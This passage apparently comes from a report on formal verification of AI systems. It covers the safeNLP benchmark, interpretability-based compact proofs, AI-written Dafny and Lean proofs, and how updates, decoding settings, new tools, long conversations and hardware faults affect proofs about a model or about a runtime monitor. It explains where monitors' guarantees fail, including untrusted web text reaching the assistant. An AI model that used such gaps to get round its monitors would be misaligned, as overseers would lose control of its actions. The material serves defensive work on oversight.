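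Compositional verification therefore works best around the model, for example through contracts on each call to it or small controllers that follow a large planner's routes. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 applies the idea to text. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. To get a range of inputs, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box containing their numerical versions. The verifier has to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

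This proof is feasible because the network is small, but it doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers. If a new wording of the question produces numbers outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Short proofs from a model's mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used it to shorten proofs about small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

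Suppose a model is trained to find the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running it on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove exactly how often it is right. If researchers discover that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, they could instead check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of values, check the copying for each of the 64 values, and bound the effect of the rest of the network. This takes far less work and still gives a valid lower bound on accuracy.

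*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a model's parameters and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. Better explanations lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. A bad explanation makes the bound too loose to be useful, but the bound is still valid, so the method also tests explanations.

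The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless errors. Any explanation leaves out small, irregular effects, and a proof has to allow for all of them acting in the worst direction. If a hundred effects each change a score by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total change of 1, even though the total would typically be about 0.1 if their directions were random. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical error instead, but the result would no longer be a worst-case guarantee.

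Their transformers had a single layer and lacked two standard components of language models. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) later used the same method, according to *Evaluating Explanations*. To apply the method to the shop's assistant, researchers would need a faithful explanation of why the model withholds addresses, which is much harder to obtain than an explanation of how a model finds the largest of four numbers.

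### Proofs written by AI

An AI system can also write the proof. Nobody has to trust the system, because a separate program checks each step. In Lean, only a small kernel has to be correct. The language Dafny relies on a large automatic solver instead, so users of its proofs have to trust more code.

A widely repeated success rate of 3.69 percent suggests that language models are bad at proofs about programs with several parts. Li and Song cite the figure, which comes from *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contains 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions. The researchers removed the functions' contracts, and 13 models had to write new ones that the verifier would accept.

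In a typical failure, a model wrote a contract for a function that sums a number's digits but left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function needed that guarantee, so the whole proof failed although the code was correct.

Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 3.69 percent across the 13 models with eight attempts per program, but the entries in their table for eight attempts average about 1.3 percent. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7 percent, and three models solved nothing. In the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs, and the best model solved only 2 percent of the chains.

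The paper attributes these failures to the architecture of language models. However, the researchers had used Claude Sonnet 4 to build the benchmark, and it had produced verified versions of all 300 programs, working on small fragments with up to ten rounds of correction based on the verifier's error messages. When the same model was tested on the benchmark, it solved 3.3 percent. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from having to write all the contracts in one go.

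Results on single functions have improved quickly. DafnyBench contains 782 programs that keep their specifications but have had the hints that the verifier needs removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent for a single newer model. About 96 percent of the programs were solved by at least one of the newer models. Better use of the verifier also helps. With the system in *DafnyPro* (2026), even Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from DafnyCOMP, where the models also had to write the specifications.

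In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, which can be checked by computer, so readers don't have to rely on the model's judgement for those results. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Skill in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to software. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 proof tasks from open-source verification projects written in Lean. Provers tuned for mathematics did poorly on them, and success depended strongly on how much of the surrounding project a proof relied on. OpenAI's results are newer than all these software tests, so the current limit is probably higher than the tests suggest.

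AI systems have begun to write verifiers as well as proofs. Over two months, two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Such a tool is only as trustworthy as its code, unless it also produces proofs that a separate program can check. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network, but they learn of a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. In the long term, they want to require checkable proofs.

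None of this guarantees that a useful proof about a large model exists. If every proof of a property is astronomically long, even a very capable author can't write one down. AI-written proofs are most promising for the ordinary software around the model, such as the shop's refund monitor, where the proofs are short and people can state what the program should do.

### What changes after deployment

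Once a system is in use, its owners keep changing it. How a change affects a proof depends on whether the proof is about the model or about a separate program that checks the model's actions.

| Change | Proof about the model's responses | Proof about a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | No longer applies | Still applies |
| New decoding settings | No longer applies | Still applies |
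| New tool | Doesn't cover the new prompts | Covers the tool only if the rules do |
| Longer conversation | Doesn't cover the new prompts | Still applies if the monitor keeps the full record |
| Hardware fault | May fail | May fail if the fault affects the monitor |

Changing a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, produces a different model, even if the company calls the change a minor update. A proof could in theory include a safety margin to cover such changes. If no token's probability rises by more than 1 percent of its old value, the bound grows by a factor of at most about 1.4 for 32-token responses and about 145 for 500-token responses. But the company would have to prove that limit for every possible text, which is likely to be as hard as the original proof.

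Verifying the new model from scratch is usually simpler. BEAVER is fast enough for a company to run it on a few hundred prompts before every release. The company could also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified weights and configure the server to load only files that match it. This would catch an accidental replacement, but it wouldn't show whether the replacement was safe.

Decoding settings are easier to change by accident because they are often just numbers in a configuration file. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next token begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a leak with probability 0.1, the chance of a leak rises to 25 percent at temperature 2 and falls to 1.2 percent at temperature 0.5. A start-up check can compare the settings with the verified ones and stop the system if they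 differ.

New tools change what the model reads as well as what it can do. If the shop adds a web search, the assistant will receive text from strangers' websites, and a proof about customers' questions does not cover that text. A monitor that blocks every unlisted tool will block the new one until somebody lists it. The shop then has to work out which existing rules should apply to it. A tool that runs arbitrary programs is especially difficult, because Rice's theorem then applies to what the assistant does with it. The shop would have to limit what those programs can access.

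As a conversation grows, the model's prompts can move beyond those covered by the proof, even if nobody changes the system. By the tenth message, the prompt contains nine earlier exchanges, including the model's own answers. If a proof covered every possible history and limited the chance of a violation to one in a million per response, the chance of any violation in a hundred responses would be at most one in 10,000. Covering every history is hard because, even if the shop capped the length of conversations, there would be far too many to check individually. A monitor has an easier task if it keeps its own record of the conversation. If it read only the text that still fits in the model's prompt, it might miss the message in which the customer verified her identity.

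Customers of a closed model can't do most of these proofs, because they don't have the weights and may not receive the token probabilities. The company could verify the model and publish the result, but customers couldn't tell whether the answers they receive come from that model. Secure hardware might help by signing a statement of which weights it has loaded. Customers can also test samples of responses, but the results apply only to the version they tested. A monitor on the customer's own computers works whichever model the company is running.

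Even when the software works correctly, small numerical differences can make a borderline counterexample pass in one environment and fail in another. VNN-COMP 2026 therefore judged counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. This makes the verdict repeatable, but a product may run on different software. A proof with a wide margin will usually still hold despite such differences.

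Hardware faults can do much more damage. In the standard 32-bit format, changing a single bit can turn a parameter of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A network with such a parameter could produce almost anything, and a proof that assumes correct arithmetic doesn't cover it. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults. When a fault isn't repaired, a monitor on a separate machine can still block a forbidden action that results, because the monitor's proof holds for any model output. To guard against a fault in the monitor, the shop could run two copies on different machines and require both to approve each refund, though both copies would share any bug in the program.
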